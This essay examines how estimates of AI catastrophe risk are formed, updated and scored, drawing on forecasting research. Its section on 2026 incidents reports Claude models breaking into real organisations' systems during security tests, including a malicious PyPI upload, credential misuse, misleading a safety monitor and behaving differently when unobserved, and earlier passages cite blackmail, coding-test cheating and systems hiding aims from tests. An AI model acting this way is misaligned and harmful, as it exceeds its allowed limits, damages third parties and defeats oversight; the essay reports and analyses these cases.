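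In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (2021), the economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin developed a general test of rational updating that doesn't depend on how the evidence arrives. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in a person's credence. Uncertainty is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is her credence, so it is highest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. For a rational person, the expected movement over any period equals the expected reduction in uncertainty.

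The proof takes one line of algebra. If a credence goes from *p* to *p′*, then:

movement − reduction in uncertainty = (2*p* − 1)(*p* − *p′*)

By the martingale property, *p′* equals *p* on average, so the right-hand side averages zero. In Carlsmith's example, the square of the move from 42% to 50% is 0.0064, and the square of the move from 42% to 10% is 0.1024. Their average, weighted by their probabilities of 80% and 20%, is 0.0256. Uncertainty falls from 0.2436 to an average of 0.218, also a drop of 0.0256. From a starting credence of 50%, Kwa's steady trickle of evidence and Chan's single burst have the same expected movement, 0.25.

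One person's history of estimates can show that they have moved too much. For a question that starts at 50%, total movement should exceed about 2.07 no more than 5% of the time. Someone whose P(doom) had swung between 40% and 60% more than 50 times would be over that limit. One person's history can't show that they have moved too little, because a rational person's estimate may change by only tiny amounts for a long time, as Omar's does while nothing goes wrong.

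Augenblick and Rabin tried the test on 3,408 volunteers who forecast 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. In a 2019 working version of the paper, they report that the volunteers' estimates moved about 20% more than their reduction in uncertainty justified, and that 64% of the volunteers moved their estimates too much. Those who did so in the first half of a year tended to do so again in the second half. Random errors in reporting would have to be implausibly large to explain the result. By contrast, prices on the betting exchange Betfair moved only about 5% too much, and a computer program's estimates of baseball teams' chances during games moved about 7% too little.

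Excess movement can come from overreacting to news or from forgetting what one knew before. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) gave 500 people clues of 16 different strengths about which of two possibilities was true. People treated very weak clues as about twice as strong as they were, and strong clues as weaker than they were.

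Data from sports betting and stock options showed a similar pattern: estimates moved too much when the outcome was far off and too little as it approached. If this carries over to AI, people who follow the news will probably overreact to a single product launch or resignation and underreact to the rare event that should change their minds.

Good forecasters do revise often, but by small amounts. In *Small steps to accuracy* (2020), Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues found that people who update in increments are more accurate. An article in Scientific American describes an experiment in which about half of the forecasters, chosen at random, received an hour of training. The trained forecasters then made smaller and more frequent revisions than the others, and their forecasts were better. The training may also have improved their accuracy in other ways, so the experiment doesn't prove that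 small steps were the cause.

A person can pass Augenblick and Rabin's test with a badly wrong estimate, because the test can't detect a poor starting estimate or show that someone ignored a piece of evidence altogether. The test also needs a lot of data when estimates are low. As a rule of thumb, Augenblick and Rabin want a total movement of at least 3 before they trust an average over many people. About a dozen complete histories should provide that much if people start at 50%, but it would take about 300 if they start at 1%.

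## How high estimates have responded to evidence

Augenblick and Rabin's test can detect that someone changes their estimate too much, but not that they ignore one kind of news altogether. Critics say people with very high estimates do this by treating a model's good behaviour as concealment and its bad behaviour as confirmation, so that nothing a model does can reassure them.

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue that Yudkowsky and Soares count AI's bad behaviour as evidence for their theory but give little weight to its good behaviour. Barnett and his co-authors founded Mechanize, a company that wants to automate work with AI, so they have an interest in the answer. They point to the online appendix of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where Yudkowsky and Soares write that a chatbot's friendliness is "just not very much evidence about its internal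 state", because its makers trained it until it talked that way. The same appendix lists six kinds of bad behaviour as just what the book's theory predicts, including blackmail by Claude Opus 4, cheating on coding tasks by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues reply that any kindness could be discounted this way. A colleague who brings in home-made cookies might be planning to poison everyone, but without specific evidence we don't believe it.

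### When a pass should move an estimate less than a failure

Suppose Ines thinks there is a 60% chance that a new AI system is misaligned. She gives it a safety test that 90% of aligned systems would pass. She thinks 70% of misaligned systems would pass too, because many would hide their aims.

Of 100 such systems, 60 are misaligned, and 42 of those pass. The other 40 are aligned, and 36 of those pass. If the system passes, the chance that it is misaligned is 42 out of 78, or about 54%. If it fails, the chance is 18 out of 22, or about 82%. A pass therefore lowers her estimate by 6 points, while a failure raises it by 22. This difference may look like bias to an outsider, but she expects 78 passes for every 22 failures, so the average of her estimates after the test is still 60%, as the martingale property requires.

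Her reasoning would be inconsistent if she refused to lower her estimate after a pass but still raised it after a failure. Suppose she decides that misaligned systems are so good at hiding that 99% of them would pass. A pass then raises her estimate slightly, to 62%, but a failure lowers it to 13%, because most of the systems that fail are aligned ones that make mistakes.

The effect of repeated passes also depends on whether the tests are independent. If each test is an independent chance to catch a misaligned system, ten passes in a row lower Ines's estimate from 60% to about 11%. If instead the same 70% of misaligned systems can hide from every test, and the same 90% of aligned systems always pass, the first pass lowers her estimate to 54% and the other nine don't change it.

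Barnett and colleagues treat the millions of harmless conversations people have with AI every day as a great deal of evidence, while Yudkowsky and Soares treat them as hardly any. Yudkowsky and Soares have the better argument about polite conversation, because developers train for it directly. Good behaviour in unfamiliar situations, with new tools and nobody checking each step, should count for more.

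### Whether the theory could have failed

The six kinds of bad behaviour can support the theory only if their absence would have counted against it. Someone who would have been just as worried without the blackmail and the cheating can't use them as evidence. But Yudkowsky and Soares can give more weight to bad behaviour than to good without contradicting themselves. Developers train models not to blackmail people, so blackmail is less likely if that training works well than if it doesn't.

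Barnett and colleagues also argue that because people blackmail, cheat and flatter too, the list is evidence against the book, which predicts alien motives. This reasoning lets their own theory accommodate a lot of bad news. If blackmail by an AI is reassuring because humans do it, it is hard to say what AI behaviour would worry them. A superintelligence with ordinary human greed could also be very dangerous, so whether AI motives are human or alien matters more to the book's argument than to P(doom).

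Critics of high estimates also argue that the theory behind them most naturally predicts AIs plotting to kill everyone, and that people rarely catch one doing so. But under that theory, a system too weak to win has good reason not to try, so the rarity of such plots is weak evidence either way.

Whether a theory is falsifiable also depends on which rival view it is compared with. People who warned decades ago that AI would become general and pursue goals made a risky prediction, since others expected it to remain a set of narrow tools, and their prediction has held up well. But they have made few predictions about the time before superintelligence that differ from those of someone like Barnett, who also expects very capable AI but thinks it will behave acceptably. So their record supports their views on how capable AI would become much more than their views on whether it will kill us.

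### The break-ins of 2026

On July 30, 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations during security tests. It found a fourth case in August, and a search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious. Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model must break into a target machine and find hidden information. The model was told it had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left it connected.

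In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public store programmers use to install most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model then used credentials leaked by one of them to get into a security company's database.

Anthropic said in July that the models seemed to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. In its September assessment, it withdrew that explanation, writing that it shouldn't have relied on what Claude said it believed. Its researchers had re-run Mythos 5 from points in the middle of the incident, adding stronger signs that the systems were real. The model usually carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies that saw the same outputs without the earlier steps were much more likely to recognise a real system.

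Anthropic concluded that the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and were willing to cause harm to finish a task. It found no attempt to hide evidence, no coordination between models and no goals beyond the assigned task. METR is investigating independently, which matters because Anthropic was judging its own product.

These findings affect two separate worries. The first is that current training produces systems that will do damage to complete a task, and the incidents are clear evidence for it. The second is that models already hide aims of their own. Someone with this worry should have expected at least some attempts to cover tracks, so their absence should lower that part of the person's estimate. The drop should be small, because a model that treats its surroundings as a simulation has little reason to hide anything.

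Anthropic also reported less reassuring signs. Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm when researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answers. The model's stated reasoning also misled one of Anthropic's newer monitors, which treated the environment as simulated and would have missed the incident.

People interpret the incidents differently. David Krueger, who runs Evitable, a nonprofit focused on large-scale AI risks, told the Los Angeles Times that "we need to stop AI now" and that waiting for more signs was too dangerous. The optimists in the same article expect people to fix such problems as they appear, the way they did with Y2K. They also think that even a very strong AI would need humans to build and control things in the physical world.

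McKerchar's *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, written for the security company Sophos the day after the July report, attributes the break-ins to a failure of containment that ordinary security practice could prevent. Anthropic agrees that the break-ins would not have happened if it had isolated the tests properly, but McKerchar's title repeats the explanation that Anthropic later withdrew. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* suggests that the disclosure might be partly marketing and points out that people had prompted the models to hack.

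It was reassuring in July that an internal research model had stopped its attack once it realised that the target was real. But when Anthropic re-ran that moment, the model continued the attack in most of the new runs, so the first result may have been luck.

Results from newer models give optimists some support. In a simulated copy of the task, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two later models did so about 30% of the time. This is the gradual improvement through testing and repair that Barnett and colleagues expect. However, Anthropic's checks before release had not revealed this problem in Mythos 5, and the company is unsure how far simulation results apply to the real world.

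People who had already expected incidents like these should not have changed their P(doom) much, but those who thought current models would stay within the limits of a test had more reason to change theirs.

### People who changed their numbers

In June 2025 the blogger Liam Robins debated AI risk with Liron Shapira, who hosts the show *Doom Debates* and puts P(doom) at about 50%. In *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why* (2025), Robins worked through eleven claims that Shapira uses to identify where people disagree, such as "AGI isn't coming soon". This gave him an estimate of 30.63%, which he then reduced to 2.76% with three discounts. A little over a year later, he raised his estimate to 17.42% in a second post, on the Effective Altruism Forum.

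| Step | June 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate from the eleven claims | 30.63% | 42.22% |
| Past predictions of doom have failed | Multiply by 0.75 | Dropped |
| Superforecasters give low figures | Multiply by 0.2 | 60% weight on their 0.88% |
| Developers and officials seem calm | Multiply by 0.6 | Dropped |
| Final estimate | 2.76% | 17.42% |

The second post gives the earlier figures as 37.5% and 3.38%, so he seems to have revised the calculation in between. By his account, his estimate from the claims rose by less than 5 points. Progress in AI strengthened his view that AGI would arrive by 2040. He also became less hopeful that intelligence makes a system moral, because models had broken into outside systems while admitting that it was wrong. But the public response to these incidents made him more optimistic that people would detect and stop a rogue AI. He raised that chance from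 20% to 30% because the danger seemed to be emerging gradually and governments had begun to react.

With the old discounts, his new starting figure would have given only 3.8%. Almost all of the rise came from changes in whom he trusted. He gave superforecasters less weight partly because they had given AI only a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. He dropped the discount for insiders after many of them publicly called for action. A reader who worked in government had advised him to drop it a year earlier.

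The first post also shows how an estimate can stay low whatever the evidence. Robins multiplied his probability by three discounts that together come to 0.09, so, as a commenter pointed out, he could never have ended above 9%, even if he had been certain of doom after considering the claims. He should have applied the discounts to the odds, which would turn 99% into 90%. At his actual starting point, this correction only raises the result from 2.76% to 3.8%.

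Hinton's published estimate has changed less than his reasons for it. When he left Google in 2023, he said he had once thought that machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, and no longer thought so. In 2024 he said he personally put the risk above 50%, but gave 10% to 20% to allow for people who disagreed with him. That December he told BBC radio that the chance of extinction within three decades was 10% to 20%. Newspapers reported this as a rise from his earlier 10%, although he had answered "not really" when the interviewer asked whether his view had changed. In 2025 he said he had become more optimistic, because developers might be able to give AI something like a mother's instinct to protect her child. His estimate in August 2026 was still 10% to 20%. The top of that range is double the bottom, so his view could have changed a good deal without changing the range.

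Two of FRI's concerned participants lowered their estimates in 2023, one because governments had begun to take AI seriously and the other because of how other species had fared alongside humans. Bengio, who doesn't attach a number to his view, said in January 2026 that he had become much more optimistic over the previous year. He credited his nonprofit LawZero's work on an AI that would explain and predict without having goals of its own. None of the three said that a model's good behaviour had reassured them, which gives the critics' complaint some support, but three cases are far too few to settle it.

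Other people revise their estimates because they change which dangers they count. An economist whom Shapira interviewed had considered little except the danger of a superintelligence killing us. He raised his P(doom) after noticing that most forecasters were worried about other things, although he still thought a superintelligence would have little reason to kill us. In *Living with a 50% P(AI Doom)*, Shapira gave his own estimate in summer 2026 as 50%, the same figure that Robins had reported a year earlier. Good and bad news may have cancelled out, or he may not have recalculated it.

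### What could lower the highest estimates

Yudkowsky and Soares expect no second try, so they think engineers can test ideas only before AI is strong enough to defeat humanity but need them to work afterwards. On this view, good behaviour by today's systems can't settle whether stronger systems will be safe.

Suppose someone puts P(doom) at 60% and thinks each of the next ten generations of AI is equally likely to be the fatal one. Her estimate should fall to 43% after five harmless generations and to 13% after nine. If she instead puts 55 of the 60 percentage points on the tenth generation, her estimate should still be 58% after nine harmless ones. Both views are consistent, but under the second, experience can barely lower her estimate before the generation she considers most dangerous arrives.

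Barnett and colleagues doubt the line is so sharp. They compare AI to Microsoft, which would be hard to shut down but couldn't take over the world. If AI systems spend years at that level of power, people can watch how the systems behave when they are able to resist, and Yudkowsky and Soares should accept that evidence too.

Their argument would also be weaker if there were a reliable way to tell what an AI wants from its internal numbers, because it assumes that nobody can do this. Anthropic used early tools for this on Mythos 5, but they gave only weak evidence. A working international ban would lower the overall chance of doom, because the book predicts doom only if someone builds superintelligence. Soares's main remaining hope is a surprise that nobody has thought of, which is hard to specify in advance.

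### Earlier predictions that failed or held

Yudkowsky has already changed his mind about AI once. According to the Los Angeles Times, he first expected superhuman AI to be friendly. In 2000 he co-founded the organisation that became MIRI, intending to build such an AI, but he later concluded that superhuman AI would probably be lethal.

Some of Yudkowsky's early forecasts were badly wrong. Shariatmadari (2025), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, notes that Yudkowsky once said nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010". *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* collects several of his dramatic and overconfident predictions, but it deliberately picks bad ones and says that a full survey would make his record look better. Yudkowsky has disavowed the oldest predictions.

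In 2008 Yudkowsky debated the economist Robin Hanson about how AI would arrive. Yudkowsky thought a small project might find a few deep insights and build an AI that improved itself very quickly, while Hanson expected slower progress spread across many systems. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* (FOOM is slang for such a rapid take-off) concludes that Hanson probably did a little better, though clear predictions were hard to find in the 700 pages of debate.

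In an exchange in 2021 and 2022, Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance to an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Christiano gave 8%. AI systems reached gold-medal level in 2025, which favours Yudkowsky's forecast by a factor of about two. This is modest evidence about the speed of AI progress and has little bearing on whether AI will be hostile.

Barnett and colleagues add that Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee language models, or how easily developers could make them behave in a friendly way. The usual defence is that MIRI always expected a capable AI to understand human values and doubted only that it would care about them. This is a fair reading of the central argument, but it means that the friendliness of current models is weak evidence for or against that argument.

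The failed forecasts are evidence about Yudkowsky's judgement, so they matter more to people who defer to him than to someone who has checked the argument for herself. Shariatmadari observes that a person can be overconfident, inconsistent and a serial predictor of doom, and still be right. He adds that readers have every incentive to disbelieve the book's arguments and should watch for that bias in themselves.

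### What happens after a prophecy fails

The best-known study of failed prediction is *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. They joined a small group around Dorothy Martin, a Chicago-area woman who said aliens had warned her of a great flood on December 21, 1954, and had promised to rescue her followers by flying saucer. When neither the flood nor the saucers came, Martin announced that the group's goodness had persuaded God to call off the disaster. According to the book, the believers then became more convinced and began to seek converts, which they had hardly done before. Festinger attributed this to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that clash with each other or with the facts.

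*When Prophecy Fails* would suggest that people who have given up careers or friendships over AI risk will respond to a failed prediction by warning others more loudly. The historical evidence for this is now weak. In *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, Kelly (2025; an independent scholar, not the philosopher of the same name) uses newly opened archives to show that the group in the book had sought converts for months before the flood was due. It broke up after the flood failed to come. Its leader, Dorothy Martin, told a magazine that she hadn't really expected aliens to pick her up physically, and the many volumes of her later teachings don't defend the prophecy.

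The researchers also interfered. Riecken had let the group believe he had special spiritual standing. On the night of the failure he told a leading member that he was losing his faith, then went back inside and declared his doubts were gone. Martin wrote the message explaining the missing flood only after this declaration.

Other studies give the theory little support. Kelly reports that failed predictions reduced recruitment among Jehovah's Witnesses and left a Baha'i group smaller and less enthusiastic. Researchers who studied a Pentecostal group in the early 1960s did not find the surge in recruiting that Festinger's theory predicts. Kelly also argues that scholars overestimate how often groups survive failed predictions, because groups that collapse leave fewer traces.

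Martin and her closest followers, the Laugheads, kept their belief in aliens and psychic messages after they gave up the flood prediction. Yudkowsky likewise remained worried about dangerous technology after he gave up the 2010 date. But his earlier move from expecting friendly AI to expecting lethal AI went against his own project and hopes, so it is hard to explain as protecting a commitment.

The comparison is also limited because Martin's prophecy named a day, so everyone could see that it had failed. Most published P(doom) figures have no date, and those that do are rarely near 100%. Hubinger, for example, thought humanity would most likely survive the ten years his estimate covers, so its survival would not show that he was wrong.

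## Whether a P(doom) can be calibrated

A single day's weather can't show whether a forecast of a 10% chance of rain was accurate, so people judge weather forecasters over many days. A footnote in *A self-governing, self-regulating system for assessing scientific predictive power* (2022) gives the standard example: over a long period, it should rain on about 20% of the days for which a forecaster gave a 20% chance. A forecaster whose probabilities match the frequencies in this way is calibrated.

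Calibration alone doesn't make a forecaster useful. Suppose it rains on three of the next ten days. Mia forecasts a 30% chance of rain every day. Leo forecasts 60% on five days, three of which turn out wet, and 0% on the other five, which all stay dry. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only Leo's forecasts help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

The Brier score reflects the difference. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counting rain as 1 and no rain as 0, so lower scores are better. Mia scores 0.21 and Leo 0.12.

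The Brier score is also a proper scoring rule, so a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating what she believes. If Mia believes the chance of rain is 30% and says 30%, she expects a score of 0.21. If she says 10% or 50%, she expects a worse score of 0.25. A rule that averaged the plain gap instead of the squared one would not be proper, because her best choice would be to say 0%. The other common proper rule, the logarithmic score, uses the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Someone who gives 0% to an event that occurs gets an infinitely bad score.

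### A single event that nobody can score

Calibration is a property of many forecasts, so a single P(doom) can't have it. We could group Hubinger's 10% with all his other 10% forecasts and check how often those come true, but they would be about quite different things. Extinction by AI can also happen only once, and nobody would be left to score the forecast, though survivors of an AI takeover could score theirs. In practice, the only result anyone can record is that the catastrophe hasn't happened yet.

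Years without a catastrophe provide very little evidence about which forecasts are accurate. Suppose one forecaster gives a 1% chance of catastrophe by the end of 2100 and another gives 20%, and both spread the risk evenly over the 74 years from the end of 2026. The first forecaster thinks ten safe years are 99.9% likely, and the second thinks they are 97.3% likely. If there is no catastrophe by the end of 2036, the evidence favours the 1% forecast by a factor of only about 1.03. Someone who initially thought the two forecasts equally likely to be right should then be a little under 51% confident in the lower one. Even if there is no catastrophe by the end of 2100, the evidence would favour it by a factor of only 1.24.

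High figures with early dates are easier to test. Three years without a catastrophe would favour a forecaster who gave a 1% chance of one in that period over a forecaster who gave 70%, by a factor of 3.3. But the 70% that Marcus Williams reportedly gives assumes no regulation and no slowdown, so if governments act, three years without a catastrophe won't count against his estimate.

### The case that the numbers are too unreliable for policy

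Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor included this problem in a broader critique in 2024, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. When they reissued it in autumn 2026, they wrote that the newer estimates were no more rigorous than the old ones. They object to governments basing policy on these estimates, not to forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises FRI's expert panel. They argue that an official who restricts what people may do, for example by limiting the open release of AI models, owes those people a justification, and that a probability alone doesn't provide one. They point out that if they announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, everyone would ask to see the evidence.

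Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic only by induction from past cases, by deduction from a reliable theory, or by pointing to a good record of subjective judgement.

Insurers estimate a driver's accident risk by induction from a group of similar drivers. The estimate might vary by 20% depending on which group they choose, which they can tolerate. People have tried to estimate the risk from AI by comparing it with the extinction of animals, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor think that none of these is evidence about whether people will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

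This is too strong. They themselves accept that no event has a single correct reference class and that AI differs only in degree. The fate of other large mammals does show that a more capable species can wipe out others without meaning to. But they are right that such cases can't pin down the risk even to within a factor of ten. Low estimates have the same weakness, since nobody can derive 0.01% from past cases either.

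The risk of a catastrophic asteroid impact can be estimated deductively. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can work out from them how often large ones should occur. Data from nuclear tests help to show how big an impact would have to be to throw up enough dust to ruin agriculture worldwide. Nobody has a comparable theory of how AI will develop and how governments will respond. Carlsmith's six premises don't provide one, because each credence is itself a judgement. They do let readers see which step they reject, which partly provides the explanation wanted by Narayanan and Kapoor, who praise FRI's 2022 tournament for publishing its participants' reasons.

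That leaves judgement backed by a track record. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no record can show whether someone is good at estimating rare events. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who know the true probability of everything they forecast. F always reports it, and G does too unless it is below 1%, when she reports 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. F is better, but they calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that F gets the better logarithmic score, and about a trillion with the Brier score.

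The totals are so large partly because F and G forecast different events, so luck on ordinary questions hides the difference between them. If both answered the same questions, their scores would differ only on the 1% of questions where the true probability is below 1%, and about 100,000 questions would be enough to tell them apart. If every question were about an event that unlikely, about a thousand would be enough. So a test could identify someone who habitually overestimates rare events. But existing tournaments are far too small, and skill at forecasting ordinary rare events might not extend to AI.

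Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that scoring pushes estimates up. The logarithmic score heavily penalizes a forecaster for giving too low a probability to something that happens, so they think one who is unsure will choose the top of her range. But under a proper scoring rule, as they acknowledge in a footnote, she can expect the best score by stating the average of the range. If she thinks 0.01%, 0.1% and 1% are equally likely to be right, she should say 0.37%. On a logarithmic scale, this is much nearer the top of the range than the bottom, but it is the correct probability, just as it would be if those were the chances of drawing a marked ball from three urns and she were about to draw from one without knowing which.

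### Refusing to give a number

A government that ignores every P(doom) still has to decide what to do about AI. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a newsletter article by an experienced forecaster, argues that any decision contains an implicit forecast.

Suppose a safety rule would cost $10 billion and cut the chance of catastrophe by a tenth, and a government values avoiding the catastrophe at $100 trillion. The rule is worth its cost if P(doom) is above 0.1%. A government that accepts these figures but rejects the rule as too expensive is acting as if P(doom) were below 0.1%, even if no official has stated an estimate.

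However, such an implicit number is only a limit. The government doesn't have to choose between 1% and 20%, because the rule is worth having at either. But it needs to know how much the rule would reduce the risk, and a P(doom) doesn't include that, as a reader of the essay pointed out. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit a wide range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible.

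Another reader replied that such policies should also be good enough if the risk is high. He also asked how Narayanan and Kapoor could know that restrictions on AI development are "likely to increase x-risk", as they claim, if nobody can estimate the risk. The objection is fair. Narayanan and Kapoor explain in a footnote that they look only for reasons estimates might be too high, because people who want to limit others' freedom should carry the burden of proof. That is a reasonable political principle, but it doesn't make a low estimate more likely to be accurate.

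### What 38 answered questions showed

If nobody can score a P(doom), perhaps we can trust people who forecast other things well. The Forecasting Research Institute designed its 2022 tournament partly to test this, by mixing questions about 2100 with others that would be answered within a few years. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of 172 questions that had answers by mid-2025.

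The most and least accurate groups differed in overall accuracy by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could be due to chance. But the superforecasters underestimated AI progress more than the specialists did. The table shows the probability each group gave to what AI achieved.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
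| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Each of these four results favours the specialists by a factor of between two and four. Multiplying the factors gives about 65, but that would be double counting, since all four results stem largely from AI in general improving faster than people expected. A fair overall factor is probably not much more than four.

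The specialists' advantage did not extend to climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the specialists' $3.50.

Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2024 that anyone who gives these estimates any weight should prefer the superforecasters', because earlier research had found forecasting experts more accurate than subject experts. The tournament's results weaken that argument, especially for AI. Shendruk (2026) makes a popular version of the essay's case in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, calling P(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign" and adding that experts' guesses are no better than anyone else's. The results count against this version too, because a sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant on the 38 questions.

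Beating the public is a low bar, though. Individual forecasters in the tournament didn't beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical participant's forecasts, but it still didn't beat the trend rule.

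FRI also compared each person's accuracy on the 38 questions with their long-range estimates. The correlations were all close to zero and none was statistically significant. People who forecast the near future well were about as worried about extinction as people who forecast it badly.

This could mean that skill at short-range forecasting has nothing to do with judging catastrophe, or that 38 questions measure skill too roughly to show a connection. According to Telling the Future's *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, it takes about 100 questions to tell a skilled forecaster from a lucky one. Either way, neither camp can use the tournament to claim that the better forecasters are on its side. A commenter on *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* named a few forecasters who did very well in a blogger's contests and give higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster. He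 admitted that this was a tiny sample and that he might have noticed the pattern because he shares their view.

### Scoring people on each other's forecasts

Ezra Karger, Pavel Atanasov and Philip Tetlock argue in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that ordinary forecasting tournaments work badly for this subject because feedback comes so slowly. They recommend adding reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other forecasters will say. FRI used this method for its 2022 questions about 2100.

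The evidence for reciprocal scoring comes mainly from an experiment by Karger and colleagues, in which it worked about as well as scoring people on actual outcomes. The 1,284 participants forecast ten quantities for the end of June 2021, such as COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices. Those in the reciprocal group could win $100 for coming closest to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters. On a secondary measure, based on each person's whole range of forecasts, they did slightly worse than the people scored on actual outcomes.

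*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) points out that this design is much closer to proxy scoring, in which a trusted forecast stands in for the truth. Participants in the experiment tried to match the forecast of a panel whose members had good records on similar questions. No panel has such a record for AI extinction in 2100.

Karger and colleagues illustrate a further difficulty with an example in which three forecasters win a prize only if they all give the same number for pandemic deaths over the next century. They might all say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious work. Whichever answer they share, no forecaster gains by changing it alone. To rule out the lazy answers, Karger and colleagues assume that at least one forecaster always works hard, that the others know this, and that everyone who works hard expects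 other hard workers to reach the same answer.

That last assumption is doubtful for AI, since two camps remained far apart in both of FRI's projects despite hard work. Narayanan and Kapoor add that the tournament's medians are now public. Forecasters in the next one may start from those medians and adjust them only slightly, which would make the estimates agree more without making them any better.

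A person with confidential information has a similar problem. If she knows something alarming about an unreleased model and doubts that the other team knows it, she will score better by ignoring it. Karger and colleagues propose large teams that share what they know. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the information, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5%. Large teams work for information like an obscure newspaper article, but less well for a company secret.

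In the 2022 tournament, the people who were best at predicting other participants' views gave lower estimates of catastrophe and extinction from every source. This is some evidence for low numbers, because on questions that get answers, scoring people against the crowd identifies good forecasters almost as well as scoring them against outcomes. But people tend to assume that others think as they do, so someone whose views are typical will predict the crowd well without any insight into AI.

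### Questions with earlier answers

The Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI) adversarial collaboration looked for cruxes that would resolve by 2030, so that people would have something to check. FRI compared these cruxes by their value of information, meaning how much a person expects the answer to reduce their uncertainty about the final question. For at least half the participants in each group, FRI found a question with at least 5% to 10% of the maximum possible value, which would come from learning whether the catastrophe happens.

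For a concerned participant with a P(doom) of 25%, a question of that quality would be about a reassuring event that she thinks has a 20% chance of happening by 2030. Her estimate would fall to 6.2% if it happened and rise to 29.7% if it didn't. For a sceptic at 1%, the question would be about an event with a 20% chance that would raise his estimate to 3.4% if it happened and lower it to 0.4% if it didn't. In both cases there is an 80% chance that the event won't happen and the estimate will move by less than five percentage points.

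Finding better questions is hard. In *CruxBench*, Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026) asked eight AI models to propose cruxes for 293 questions on the betting site Polymarket, then measured how far the market price moved when each crux resolved. The strongest model, since overtaken by newer ones, did only slightly better than a baseline that picked moments at random. More capable models did better, so the search may get easier. But this measure relies on prices from real-money betting, and nobody could collect on a bet that humanity will go extinct.

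Even a good crux shows only how people update on an answer, and they can update badly. FRI leaves open how much to trust a group's estimate for 2100 if its forecasts for 2030 turn out to be mostly right.

### Forecasts of progress that were too slow

Forecasters have been revising their expectations of AI upwards. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the LEAP panel's forecasts from summer 2025 with those it gave between April 20 and May 11, 2026. The panel rated how large AI's impact would be by 2040 on a scale devised by Nate Silver, where credit cards are a 7, electricity an 8, agriculture a 9 and the rise of humans a 10. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, while the public's hardly moved. The median expert gave an 80% chance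 that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

The superforecasters now expect AI to progress nearly as fast as the experts do, and on some questions faster. But Silver's scale measures the size of AI's impact, not whether it is good or bad. About 70% of the superforecasters and 58% of the experts expected AI to be good for the United States over the next 20 years.

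In October 2026 Benjamin Todd, who sits on the panel, reviewed 18 months of forecasts, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly.

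Todd forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve an open problem on the scale of a Millennium Prize problem in about 2054, but AI solved one in September 2026. Forecasters have so far been right that AI would have little effect on GDP or employment, and Todd's forecast of AI companies' revenue may turn out too high.

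Forecasts over shorter periods have been more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, against an actual 40.7%, and that forecasts were fairly close on most of the other tests. The exception was Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where forecasters expected 62% and AI reached 82%.

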